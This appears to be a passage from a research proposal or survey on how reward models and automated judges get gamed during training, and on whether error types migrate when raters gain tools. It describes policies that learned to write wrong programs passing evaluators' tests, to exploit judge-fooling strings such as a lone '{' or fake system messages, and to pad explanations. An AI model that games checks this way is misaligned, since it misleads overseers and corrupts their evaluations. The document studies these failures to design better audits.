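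Copying is harder to notice because copied sentences nearly always pass an automated check that the source supports them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied passages, with a reward equal to the share of sentences that such a checker found the passages to support. During training, one model's reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 while the share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and their match with the reference answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

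The researchers then tried subtracting a penalty for copying. Among the sentences that the model wrote itself, the share that the passages did not support fell from 4.7% before training to 0.9%, averaged over five sets of questions. But the model now declined 80% of the questions. This problem showed up in the number of supported sentences per answer that the model had written itself, which fell from 2.2 to 1.2.

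The gold audit needs a similar count of working programs and real, relevant references per 100 outputs, excluding any that the policy copied from the prompt. Auditors should also record refusals and statements too vague for any tool to test, such as "research has shown". A code-execution policy that replaces invented references with such phrases would show a negative cross effect, although readers would be little better off.

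A policy can also overcorrect. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to say whether a program was correct or buggy, and to support a "buggy" verdict with an input on which the program fails. When the expected reward for trying such an input was three times the reward for answering "correct", two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An audit that counted only missed bugs would have overlooked these false alarms.

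Researchers also need a rule for counting what a model doesn't mention, and the choice of rule can change the result. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. Other models then used the checklist to judge sentences from radiology reports. The checklists covered 10.4 findings on average before training, and 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 after it in three training runs. When the researchers entered each unmentioned finding as absent and put the findings in a fixed order, the measured benefit of training rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points with one checking model and fell from 7.0 to 3.1 with another. Most of the difference between the two came from entering the absences.

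In the gold audit, the team must likewise decide how to count an answer that never says whether its program ran. Auditors could treat the silence as a claim that the program works, or as no claim. The team should include one treatment in its frozen counting rules and also report the results under the other.

These checks don't always find a problem. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to make fewer false claims, and its rate of false claims fell by 10% even without the correction system built around it. The model made almost as many claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it hadn't improved by saying less. The count fell to 59.1 when the correction system inserted corrections into the text as the model wrote.

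### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Economists have run a similar experiment on people, which also separated the checks that create the incentive from the measurement of the outcome. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. Officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned before construction that the government's audit agency would definitely audit the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors examined the financial records and inspected the construction site, but they didn't look into who had been hired.

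Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Teams of engineers visited both audited and unaudited villages, dug ten core samples in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. The villagers didn't hear about the engineers' survey until the teams arrived.

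Some material always goes missing in construction, so Olken also built four short test roads where nobody stole anything and measured them the same way. The gold audit could similarly include outputs that the team already knows are correct, which would show how often auditors report errors that aren't there.

Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% in villages without the audits and 19.2% in villages with them. This 8.5-point drop corresponds to an own effect and just misses the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.058). When smaller structures such as culverts were included, the drop was 9.1 points (p = 0.034). In one of the alternative analyses, the drop for the roads alone was only 4.8 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

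The estimate of the cross effect came from a household survey. About 30% of households had someone who worked on the road for pay. Audits raised the chance of having such a worker by 7.9 percentage points more for relatives of village officials than for other households, and by 13.8 points more for relatives of the project's head. Hiring relatives, which the auditors weren't checking, was a possible substitute for theft.

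J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, says in a summary that local elites "shifted to nepotism". Olken was more cautious, since officials who expected an audit might have hired relatives because they trusted them to build a better road. Olken tested this by checking whether audits also increased hiring of workers with many social ties, who should be trustworthy for similar reasons, and found no significant effect. That made nepotism the likelier explanation, but Olken called the evidence "by no means definitive".

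Another part of the experiment shows that monitoring one kind of theft needn't increase another. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the public meetings where officials accounted for the money. Missing spending on labor fell by 14 to 22 points, depending on the analysis. Missing spending on materials, which villagers had less personal reason to watch, barely changed (+1.4 points at most, well within chance). Because materials made up most of the cost, total missing spending hardly changed.

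Olken's two outcomes, stolen materials and jobs for relatives, are also in different units, so they can't be added together. Similarly, 16 fewer code errors and 7 more invented references aren't necessarily a net gain of 9, because a code error may show up when someone runs the program, while an invented reference can go unnoticed for years. The team should report each effect separately and leave any weighting to readers who know how they will use the model.

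### What a cross effect says about intent

Olken's officials knew that auditors were coming, so it makes sense to ask what they intended. But the policies' prompts are the same in every arm and don't mention the raters' tools, so the tools can affect a policy only through the rewards its outputs earn. Training can produce a cross effect of +7 through the competition for reward described earlier, simply by making accepted outputs more probable, even if the policy doesn't represent its raters or plan to mislead them.

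A cross effect also doesn't show that the policy has any information that its references are invented, which takes a different kind of measurement. In another of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, a model judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. It was rewarded for answering "it follows" even without a valid proof, but for "it doesn't follow" only when it listed everything that did follow. In some runs the model almost stopped answering "it doesn't follow", even where that was right. The researchers had earlier fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two cases apart. In the easier version of the task, the probe could still do so after the model had almost stopped giving that answer. This showed that the model still had the information, which the change in its answers alone couldn't have shown.

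Invented references may be different, because a model can produce a plausible title without any internal sign that no such paper exists. Prasad and colleagues' probes, which run on their trained model's own activations, give some idea of how often such a sign is present. The probes caught only 61% of false claims, with 88% precision, as judged by a larger model with web search. The researchers also point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Showing that the model uses it requires altering the internal representation and seeing the behavior change.

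The team could run a quicker test on the finished policies by adding a sentence to each prompt saying that the reader will look up every reference. Suppose the code-execution policy invents 31 references per 100 outputs without the warning and 24 with it, while the no-tool policy invents 24 either way. The extra 7 would depend on the prospect of checking, but a learned association with the warning's wording could explain that as well as something like a plan could. If the code-execution policy still invented 31 with the warning, the test would give no evidence that its extra errors depend on who is checking.

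## Confounds in training, and a study that shows them

A gold audit can show that two arms' policies make different errors, but we can attribute the difference to the raters' tools only if the arms' training was otherwise alike. A lot can go wrong between a rater's judgment and a finished policy. For example, after a well-known study of training on human approval was published, other researchers went through its code and found unreported problems.

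### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on approval makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They took their reading task from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question they kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They took their programming task from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

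The team trained two policies on the reading task, each against its own reward model. It trained one reward model on 8,525 earlier human judgments of answers and arguments from the same task, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two chatbots' answers. The team had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task, so it gave each program a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

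After training, the people in the study judged outputs from both the initial and the trained policies. Their judgments never entered the training, so they weren't raters in the sense used so far. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage available. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program, and they could write their own test cases and run the code. None of the evaluators knew which policy had produced an output.

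| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. When the policy had been trained on judgments from the same task, the evaluators did worse than random guessing between the two answers, partly because the team counted "unsure" as a rejection.

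Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that both the starting policy and the trained one got wrong. This is a useful precaution, because otherwise the trained policy's remaining errors might have been on questions that are harder to judge, but it makes the sample small. The sampling plan implies about 100 such questions per task, and if one person judged each output, the standard error of the 18-point rise in programming would be about 7 points. The error rate rose for nine of the ten programming evaluators (p = 0.049) and for more than 70% of the reading evaluators (p = 0.003). Less effort doesn't explain the rise, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

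### Evaluators who could run the code

The programming task is the closer parallel to the proposed experiment. In a pilot, the team found that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. To imitate this, the team rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. This rule's verdicts matched the evaluators' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators and the full set of tests.

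Training against this rule taught the policy to write wrong programs that pass the kind of test people write. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, while the trained policy's often passed all three to five tests. On one problem, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the starting policy's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators couldn't follow the logic and had to rely on their tests. They contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

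The errors thus seem to have moved within a single kind, from wrong programs that a quick test exposes to wrong programs that it doesn't. About 35% of the starting policy's programs were correct. If that held after training and the false acceptance rates apply to all wrong programs, then the number of wrong programs that evaluators accept rose as well as their share, from about 19 to about 31 out of every 100 programs.

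Earlier examples assumed raters with code execution accept 20% of wrong programs throughout training. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, with code execution and ten minutes, accepted 29.6% of wrong programs from a policy that had not yet trained on any reward. The rate then rose 18 points. If the assumed 20% rose by the same amount, accepted code errors in the earlier example would go from 3.1 to 5.9 per training step. A tool that passes the pilot can therefore become much less useful during training, even if raters use it as diligently as before.

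The team also trained policies on full correctness, so that a program earned reward only if it passed all the tests for its problem. Evaluators judged those policies' outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. Evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated on programs.

Comparing the two programming policies is a little like comparing two arms of raters, because both policies were trained on the same problems from the same starting policy, with rewards that differed only in how thoroughly they checked a program. But the weaker reward is more like a rater who runs each program on two easy inputs than one who can only read it, so the comparison shows the effect of a better check rather than of having a tool at all. Both rewards were also automatic and fixed, so the comparison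 leaves out how people use a tool and how a reward model learns from them. The team counted only one kind of error, so the comparison gives something like an own effect but can't estimate a cross effect.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and began by rerunning the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original training, reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of answers. The published starting policy already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

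The cause appeared to be a setting in the code that cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that they didn't in 86% to 88% of examples. A policy that guessed on those examples and answered the others perfectly would be right about 57% of the time, or somewhat more if the shortened stories held partial clues. The reward model saw only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

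When they then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, the reward hacking disappeared. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (In an appendix that tracks accuracy during training, the rise is from 36% to 70%.)

The new result covers only one of the three settings. No people judged the new policy's answers, so the result doesn't show how convincing the remaining errors were. Besides restoring the missing text, the researchers replaced Llama 2, the original base model, with the newer Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 couldn't take in such long stories. They also asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

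Chandna and colleagues tested how much these other changes mattered by again shortening the policy's stories and hiding them from the reward model, while keeping everything else new. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the policy clearly needed the full story to learn the task. But reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the new base model or the new instructions had apparently been enough to remove that pattern. They didn't test those two changes separately because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They write in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, which is more than this test supports.

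In the programming task, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read, though they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They didn't retrain that policy. Presumably the same limits applied when the team trained on full correctness. If so, they can't fully explain the difference between the two programming policies, which is an advantage of a comparison run that shares the pipeline's faults.

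A forum version from December 2025 includes a reply from members of the original team. They say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, and that they never prompted the policies to deceive people or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that cutting text is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may do the same. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article.

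The last argument has some force, since a reward model fitted to hurried raters would be poor at checking. But the study's own evaluators had the passage for three minutes, so even they had more information than the reward model. The argument also doesn't explain why the policy should lack the story, since hurried raters would not prevent the policy from seeing the text it is supposed to answer from. The original paper presented its methods as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction, so its readers couldn't take them into account. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about a pipeline that works as intended. The programming results are stronger evidence, though no one appears to have repeated them.

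### Prompts the policy can't answer

The proposed experiment could have the same problem without anyone noticing. Shortened prompts would affect every arm equally, so they wouldn't create a false difference between arms. But when the policy can't be right, blocking one kind of error can make it switch almost entirely to another, as in the earlier example where nearly 100% of answers came to contain invented references. Migration measured on such prompts would be real, but larger than on prompts where the policy can often do the task.

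The best safeguard is a gold-reward run, which uses the same prompts, starting policy and software but rewards correctness itself. In this experiment, a script could run each program against a full set of tests and look up each reference in the catalogue. Wen and colleagues took the rise in correctness in their gold-reward run as a sign that their training worked. That test was too lenient, because accuracy on the reading task could rise by several points even with most of the stories missing. The team should decide beforehand how high accuracy should go, perhaps by having people or a stronger model answer the same prompts, and investigate if the run falls well short.

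Simpler checks would also have caught the problem. The team can log how much text the software cuts from each prompt and look for patterns such as the same letter in every answer. It can also sample answers from the starting policy and set aside prompts on which none is correct, although this will remove some prompts that the policy can answer. If the policy is right 10% of the time on a prompt, 16 attempts will include no correct answer about 19% of the time. The policy should also be able to say that it doesn't know. Wen and colleagues' reading task required a choice and an argument, so a policy without the necessary text could not answer honestly.

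### What the reward model can see

A rater with a code runner can see a program crash, but the reward model usually gets only the program's text. Suppose half of a group of equally tidy programs work, and the reward model can't distinguish them from the broken ones. At the acceptance rates in an earlier example, raters with code execution accept 88% of the working programs and 20% of the broken ones, so the reward model's best prediction is 54% for every program. Raters without tools accept 90% and 70%, so their reward model predicts 80%.

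The tool has then lowered the score of every tidy program, working or not. Fixing its programs doesn't raise the policy's reward, but writing fewer of them and supporting its answers with references instead does. The gold audit would find fewer code errors and more invented references. This would count as migration under the definition used here, since the tool caused it. But it would happen because the reward model couldn't tell working programs from broken ones as the raters could, and a company might fix that without buying its raters another tool.

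The reading task had a version of this problem. According to Chandna and colleagues, the human judges of arguments in the earlier work could rely on a tool that checked quotations against the story. The reward model learned from their verdicts but did not receive the tool's results.

The planted-error check suggested earlier for a shared reward model would reveal this problem before any policy trains. If raters with code execution catch broken programs but their reward model doesn't, the treatment isn't reaching the policy in that arm.

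The remedy is to give the reward model the evidence as well. *OpenReward* (2025) argues that reward models without search tools have to judge long answers from what they learned in training, and so tend to rely on fluency, structure and length. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), researchers trained reward models on judgments based on the question, the retrieved documents, the answer and its citation links. Here, the reward model's input would include the result of running the program in the code-execution arm and the catalogue record in the citation-lookup arm.

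Giving the reward model evidence from running the programs changes the experiment somewhat, because no rater is present when it scores the policy's outputs. A script would have to choose the inputs and run the programs. If it ran every program, it would be stricter than raters who run only 60 in 100, but it could run a similar share, chosen to match the programs raters tend to run. Even so, a reward model that reads only text is closer to what many companies have used, so it makes sense as the main version. The model that also sees evidence can then be used to check any cross effect that appears.

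### Less noise or fewer blind spots

Verification tools make labels more accurate in general, and accurate labels help a policy learn. A difference between arms might therefore come from the amount of error in the labels rather than from which errors raters can check.

Random errors in a checker can have very different effects from errors that the policy can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted both kinds in an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic answers. Random errors slowed training, but the policy ended up about as accurate as it would have been without them. Errors that it could learn to trigger were much worse. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, final accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python" instead. In the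 last case the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

A noise-matched arm can separate the effect of how often verdicts are wrong from the effect of which ones are wrong. The team randomly flips some of the code-execution arm's verdicts on programs until they are wrong as often as the no-tool arm's. With the acceptance rates above and equal numbers of working and broken programs, the team would flip about 35% of them.

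| Verdicts on programs | Accept broken programs | Accept working programs | Verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Code execution | 20% | 88% | 16% |
| Code execution, 35% flipped at random | 41% | 61% | 40% |

The first and last rows have the same error rate and the same 20-point gap between working and broken programs. But no-tool raters are fooled by particular programs, such as tidy ones, and a policy can learn to write more of those, whereas it can't learn to trigger a random flip. If the noise-matched policy eventually makes about as few code errors as the code-execution policy, the pattern of raters' errors matters most. If it ends up like the no-tool policy, the tool may have helped only by reducing noise.

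The flips should affect only verdicts on programs, because flipping overall preferences would also add noise to raters' judgments of references. This is feasible if raters judge each part of an answer separately, as in the form suggested earlier, and the reward model learns from those separate verdicts.

Heavy random noise sometimes makes a model collapse, so the team would need to test the flip rate in a pilot. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, one model scored 72% on a set of math problems after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when none were reversed. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. If the noise-matched policy collapsed, the team would learn little from it about the tool.

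### How far each policy has moved

Arms that train for the same number of steps may still change by different amounts, because cleaner labels tend to give a stronger, more consistent signal, which moves the policy further from its starting point. If training on approval tends to produce more invented references whatever tools raters have, the arm that moved furthest will have the most of them.

The penalty in Ziegler and colleagues' method includes a measure of this distance, the average log ratio between the trained policy's probability for an output and the starting model's. Suppose the starting policy invents 20 references per 100 outputs, and each unit of distance raises that number by 0.5 in every arm. If the code-execution policy has moved 14 units and the no-tool policy 8, they invent 27 and 24 references per 100 outputs. The apparent cross effect of +3 is entirely due to distance,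 since the code-execution policy also invented 24 when it was 8 units away.

The team can save copies of each policy throughout training and plot its errors against its distance from the initial policy. The main comparison should still be after an equal number of steps, because the tool affects distance. Matching on distance is also imperfect because a code-execution policy may have changed mainly in how it writes programs, and a no-tool policy in how it writes everything else.

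The same doubt applies to Wen and colleagues' comparison between rewards. A policy earns reward less often when it must pass every test than when it must pass only the two simplest, so the policy trained on full correctness may have changed less overall. That may be part of why its wrong programs fooled fewer evaluators.

### A policy with tools of its own

The students in the programming study could run the code, but the policy that wrote it couldn't. With many current assistants, such as the released o3, the model can often run its code and the person checking it can't.

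A policy that can run code may fix its broken programs in every arm, including the one whose raters can only read. Giving raters code execution would then seem to have little effect, because few errors would be left for them to catch. Similarly, a policy with access to a catalogue might invent only 2 references per 100 outputs instead of 24. If giving raters a code runner raised that number by 30%, the cross effect would be 0.6 references per 100 outputs instead of about 7, and the experiment would probably miss it. A policy's tools could also make its errors harder for raters to catch, since a policy that can run its own program on easy inputs can more easily find wrong programs that pass on those inputs.

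The policy should have the same tools in every arm, and the simplest choice for a first experiment is to give it none. The results would then apply less well to assistants that use tools, so a team with the budget could repeat the no-tool and code-execution arms with a policy that can run code. That version would need a fixed rule about whether raters see the log of what the policy ran, because the log would give raters in the no-tool arm some of the information that only code execution should provide.

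### Errors that are easier to give up

Some kinds of error are also easier for a policy to stop making than others. It can stop inventing references by leaving them out, but it has to get better at programming to stop writing broken programs for hard problems. A tool that exposes invented references will therefore tend to have a larger own effect than one that exposes broken programs, even if raters use both equally well.

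The gold-reward run gives a way to adjust for this, because it shows roughly how far each kind of error can fall with the same training. Suppose the no-tool policy makes 24 errors of each kind per 100 outputs.

| Errors per 100 outputs | No tool | With the matching tool | With gold reward | Share of removable errors that the tool removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken programs | 24 | 18 | 16 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
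| Invented references | 24 | 13 | 2 | 11 of 22 (50%) |

Citation lookup has the larger own effect (−11, against −6 for code execution), but code execution comes closer to what the policy could have achieved. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the gold-reward run, and when few errors are removable, a small difference in that run can change the percentage a lot.

Migration is likely to be lopsided for a similar reason. A policy can add an invented reference to almost any answer, but it can include a broken program only where the prompt leaves room for code. Errors could therefore move from code to citations more easily than the other way, so an experiment that tested only citation lookup could find no migration and still provide little evidence about code execution.

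## Experiments with automated judges whose gaps are known

Migration is easiest to study when researchers know in advance which wrong answers the judge accepts and can count the policy's errors without paying auditors. They can arrange both by replacing the raters with a program or a language model, whose mistakes they can measure or choose themselves, and by using tasks such as arithmetic, where a script can compute the right answer. Unlike human raters, an automated judge won't quit or look things up on a phone, and it can reward the policy directly, without a reward model in between.

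With automated judges, adding an arm takes only more computing time. Lyu and colleagues used about 242 hours of GPU time for 46 training runs and all the preparation. On different hardware, a single run of the reading task that Chandna and colleagues repeated took eight GPUs about three days, or nearly 580 hours of GPU time.

### Fourteen ways to fool a judge

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved math problems, and a second language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The researchers collected 14 such answers and tried each on seven judges, using 471 problems. One judge accepted a vague claim of proof on 90% of the problems, while another accepted none of the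 14 answers on more than 0.4%.

The judges' flaws were therefore natural, but the researchers planted the policy's tendency to use the patterns, because the original model almost never used them. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the doses rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern received every dose once. This arrangement, a Latin square, keeps the policy's use of a pattern from always rising and falling with the judge's acceptance of it.

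Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, easy and hard problems, and the three starting policies. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three used policies without planted patterns. Every ten steps, a script checked the policy's answers without affecting the reward. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that were wrong, used the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.

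Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure before training. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy used most in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, one with higher exposure and the other either accepted more readily by the judge or used more by the policy. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

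A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge, a version of another that its developers had tuned to check answers, was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Policies exploited the tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. A team that compares raters with and without a tool should likewise measure false acceptance for each kind of error, since a gain in overall accuracy could hide a weakness that the policy will learn to exploit.

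Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. The judges accepted the patterns about as often on easy problems as on hard ones, but early in training the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers to easy problems, compared with 19% to 23% on hard problems. Successful exploitation was therefore worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem. The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

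### Blocking one pattern

For four runs on hard problems, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern, wrote down which pattern they expected to win, and repeated each run with the same judge and random seed. This is the closest published test of whether closing one gap makes a policy move to another.

| Pattern that the rule rejected | Runs | First pattern exploited | Did exposure predict it? |
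|---|---|---|---|
| The one that the judge accepted most readily | 2 | The same as without the rule | Yes |
| The one that the policy had exploited first | 1 | The runner-up by exposure | Yes |
| The one that the policy had exploited first (another judge) | 1 | The third by exposure | No |

In the first two runs, the rule closed a gap that the policy would not have exploited, and the same pattern became dominant with or without it. The other two runs are more like giving raters a tool to check for the error that the policy is exploiting. In both, a different pattern became dominant, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than without the rule, in runs of 300 steps. Closing the gap delayed exploitation of the judge but didn't prevent it, because the judge's other flaws remained.

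That looks like migration, but there were only two such runs, and neither was repeated with a different seed. A new pattern also sometimes takes over without any rule. Each of the two judges had one ordinary run in which a second pattern took over later, so the rule may partly have hastened a change that would have happened anyway.

The wrong prediction was a fake system message, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. The judge already accepted about 26% of the starting policy's answers, so the message earned barely more than an average answer and never spread. The pattern that spread instead was a claim that "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct, which the same judge accepted on 61% of problems. A second score, which subtracts the average acceptance rate, ranked that claim second, so it also failed to predict the outcome.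 Both scores can therefore narrow down where errors might go but can't determine it.

The later takeovers show that an error that looked unimportant at first can be the next to spread. In one run with two planted patterns, the "advanced algorithms" claim appeared in 2.2% of the starting policy's answers and a vague claim of proof in 0.4%. The judge accepted the first on 61% of problems and the second on 90%, compared with about 22% of all answers. Both beat the average, but the policy made the "advanced algorithms" claim more often, so that claim collected more total reward and took over by step 50. Once most answers in each group made that claim, the average acceptance rate rose toward 61%. Only a pattern the judge accepted more often could still gain, and the claim of proof took over at step 70.

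The same thing happened in two other runs with two planted patterns, 10 and 130 steps after the first takeover. In all three runs, the later pattern had an exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46 accepted answers per step before training, whereas no pattern below 1.92 had been exploited in the main runs. Someone auditing the starting policy would have judged these patterns safe. In a fourth run, the more acceptable pattern had disappeared from the policy's answers by the time it could have spread, and the policy kept exploiting the first pattern.

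Suppose raters in the code-execution arm accept 70% of invented references but 85% of real references that don't support the claim. Invented references might still spread first because the policy makes them more often, and real but unsupportive ones might replace them later. The team should therefore remeasure exposure in every round of training, and the gold audit should keep counting errors that were rare at the start.

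### When a stricter check makes a worse policy

The blocked runs show that different errors are alternative ways to earn the same reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found another mechanism, in which the easiest way to satisfy a check adds an error that the check can't detect.

The task concerns rules that allow or block an action by a software agent, such as sending data to another site. Ten features of the case, including the tool, the user's role and the target, determine the decision. A policy model with four billion parameters has to state the decision and name the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each one.

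The true score of an explanation combines precision $P$, the share of named features that matter, with recall $R$, the share of a sufficient set of features that the explanation names:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose three features settle a case. Leaving aside the full reward's penalties for length and for a wrong decision, an explanation that names only two of the features has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for a score of 0.8. One that names all three plus five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, for a score of about 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision rates the second explanation higher.

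Arunkumar and colleagues trained the policy against this sufficiency check and six other degraded checkers, and also scored every output with the exact checker. The starting policy's true score was 0.731. The table shows the four rewards most relevant to padding, with two numbers where the team ran two seeds.

| Reward during training | What it can't detect | Final true score | Features named, early to late in training |
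|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Decision only | Missing and irrelevant features | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Sufficiency | Irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | Irrelevant features | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |

The decision-only reward is roughly equivalent to a no-tool arm because it doesn't check the reasons. The sufficiency check adds a test for missing features, and the policy responded by naming more features of every kind, ending with longer lists than under the decision-only reward. Neither reward can detect irrelevant features, so this resembles a positive cross effect. The comparison is rough, because the decision-only reward soon gave every output the same score, and the policy in that arm learned nothing in 137 of its 150 training steps.

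Citation lookup could create a similar incentive. Raters who can confirm that a paper exists but can't read it may teach a policy to replace invented references with real papers that don't support the claims they're cited for.

Among the other degraded checkers, one that randomly misread 5% of the features did little harm, but one that misread 15% or 30% left the policy below its starting score. Three were nearly harmless, including a language-model judge tested in a single run, because they still ranked most explanations correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues measured damage as how far a policy's final true score fell below the score of policies trained on the exact reward. When the same amount of ranking error reached the policy, checkers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that underrated them.

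They then repeated the work with different training software, a second base model and several other changes. The padding recurred in all ten runs with the sufficiency check, and the true score fell in each, by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss was smaller than in the original setup (between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218), and tests of the obvious technical explanations didn't account for the difference. The greater harm from overrating also reappeared (3.2 times), but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. In one repeat, the decision-only reward did as much damage as the sufficiency check (0.094 against 0.093). That weakens any claim that the stricter check was worse overall, but not the finding that it encouraged padding.

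The experiments by Egashira and colleagues include a simpler case of a stricter check that backfired. They trained two models on sums with decimals, using a checker that accepted wrong answers within a set distance of the right one. They then halved that range so that the checker accepted near misses on one side only. The stricter checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, especially the larger one. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate, whereas allowing errors on both sides had given it no consistent direction to drift in.

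Raters who run programs only on short inputs could create a similar one-sided reward, for programs that fail on long ones.

### Errors the model already made

Training can select an error that the starting policy already made, making it more frequent, or training can produce a new error. The distinction matters for the experiment because a team can measure existing errors before training but can't list new ones in advance.

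Zhang's comparison of two test suites provides the most detailed evidence. One arm earned reward for passing the original tests of 250 programming problems, and the other for passing a much larger set of tests. Zhang ran each arm with five random seeds for 400 steps, and repeated the experiment with two more families of small models. The arm with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the two arms' programs were about equally good on new problems.

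The extra reward was concentrated on problems with weak tests. On the 77 problems where the pre-training audit had found wrongly accepted programs, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The other two families showed the same pattern, with gaps of 46 and 34 percentage points. By the counting rules described earlier, 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were actually wrong in the first family, 45% in the second and 63% in the third, where the checking was least thorough.

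Zhang labels the next part exploratory. Several observations suggest that training had only collected reward for errors that the models already made:

- The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set was about 15% in both the first and last quarters of training in the first family. It was also flat in the third and fell in the second.
- Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models on 11 of the most persistent sources of wrong reward and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On 9 of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these as after training.
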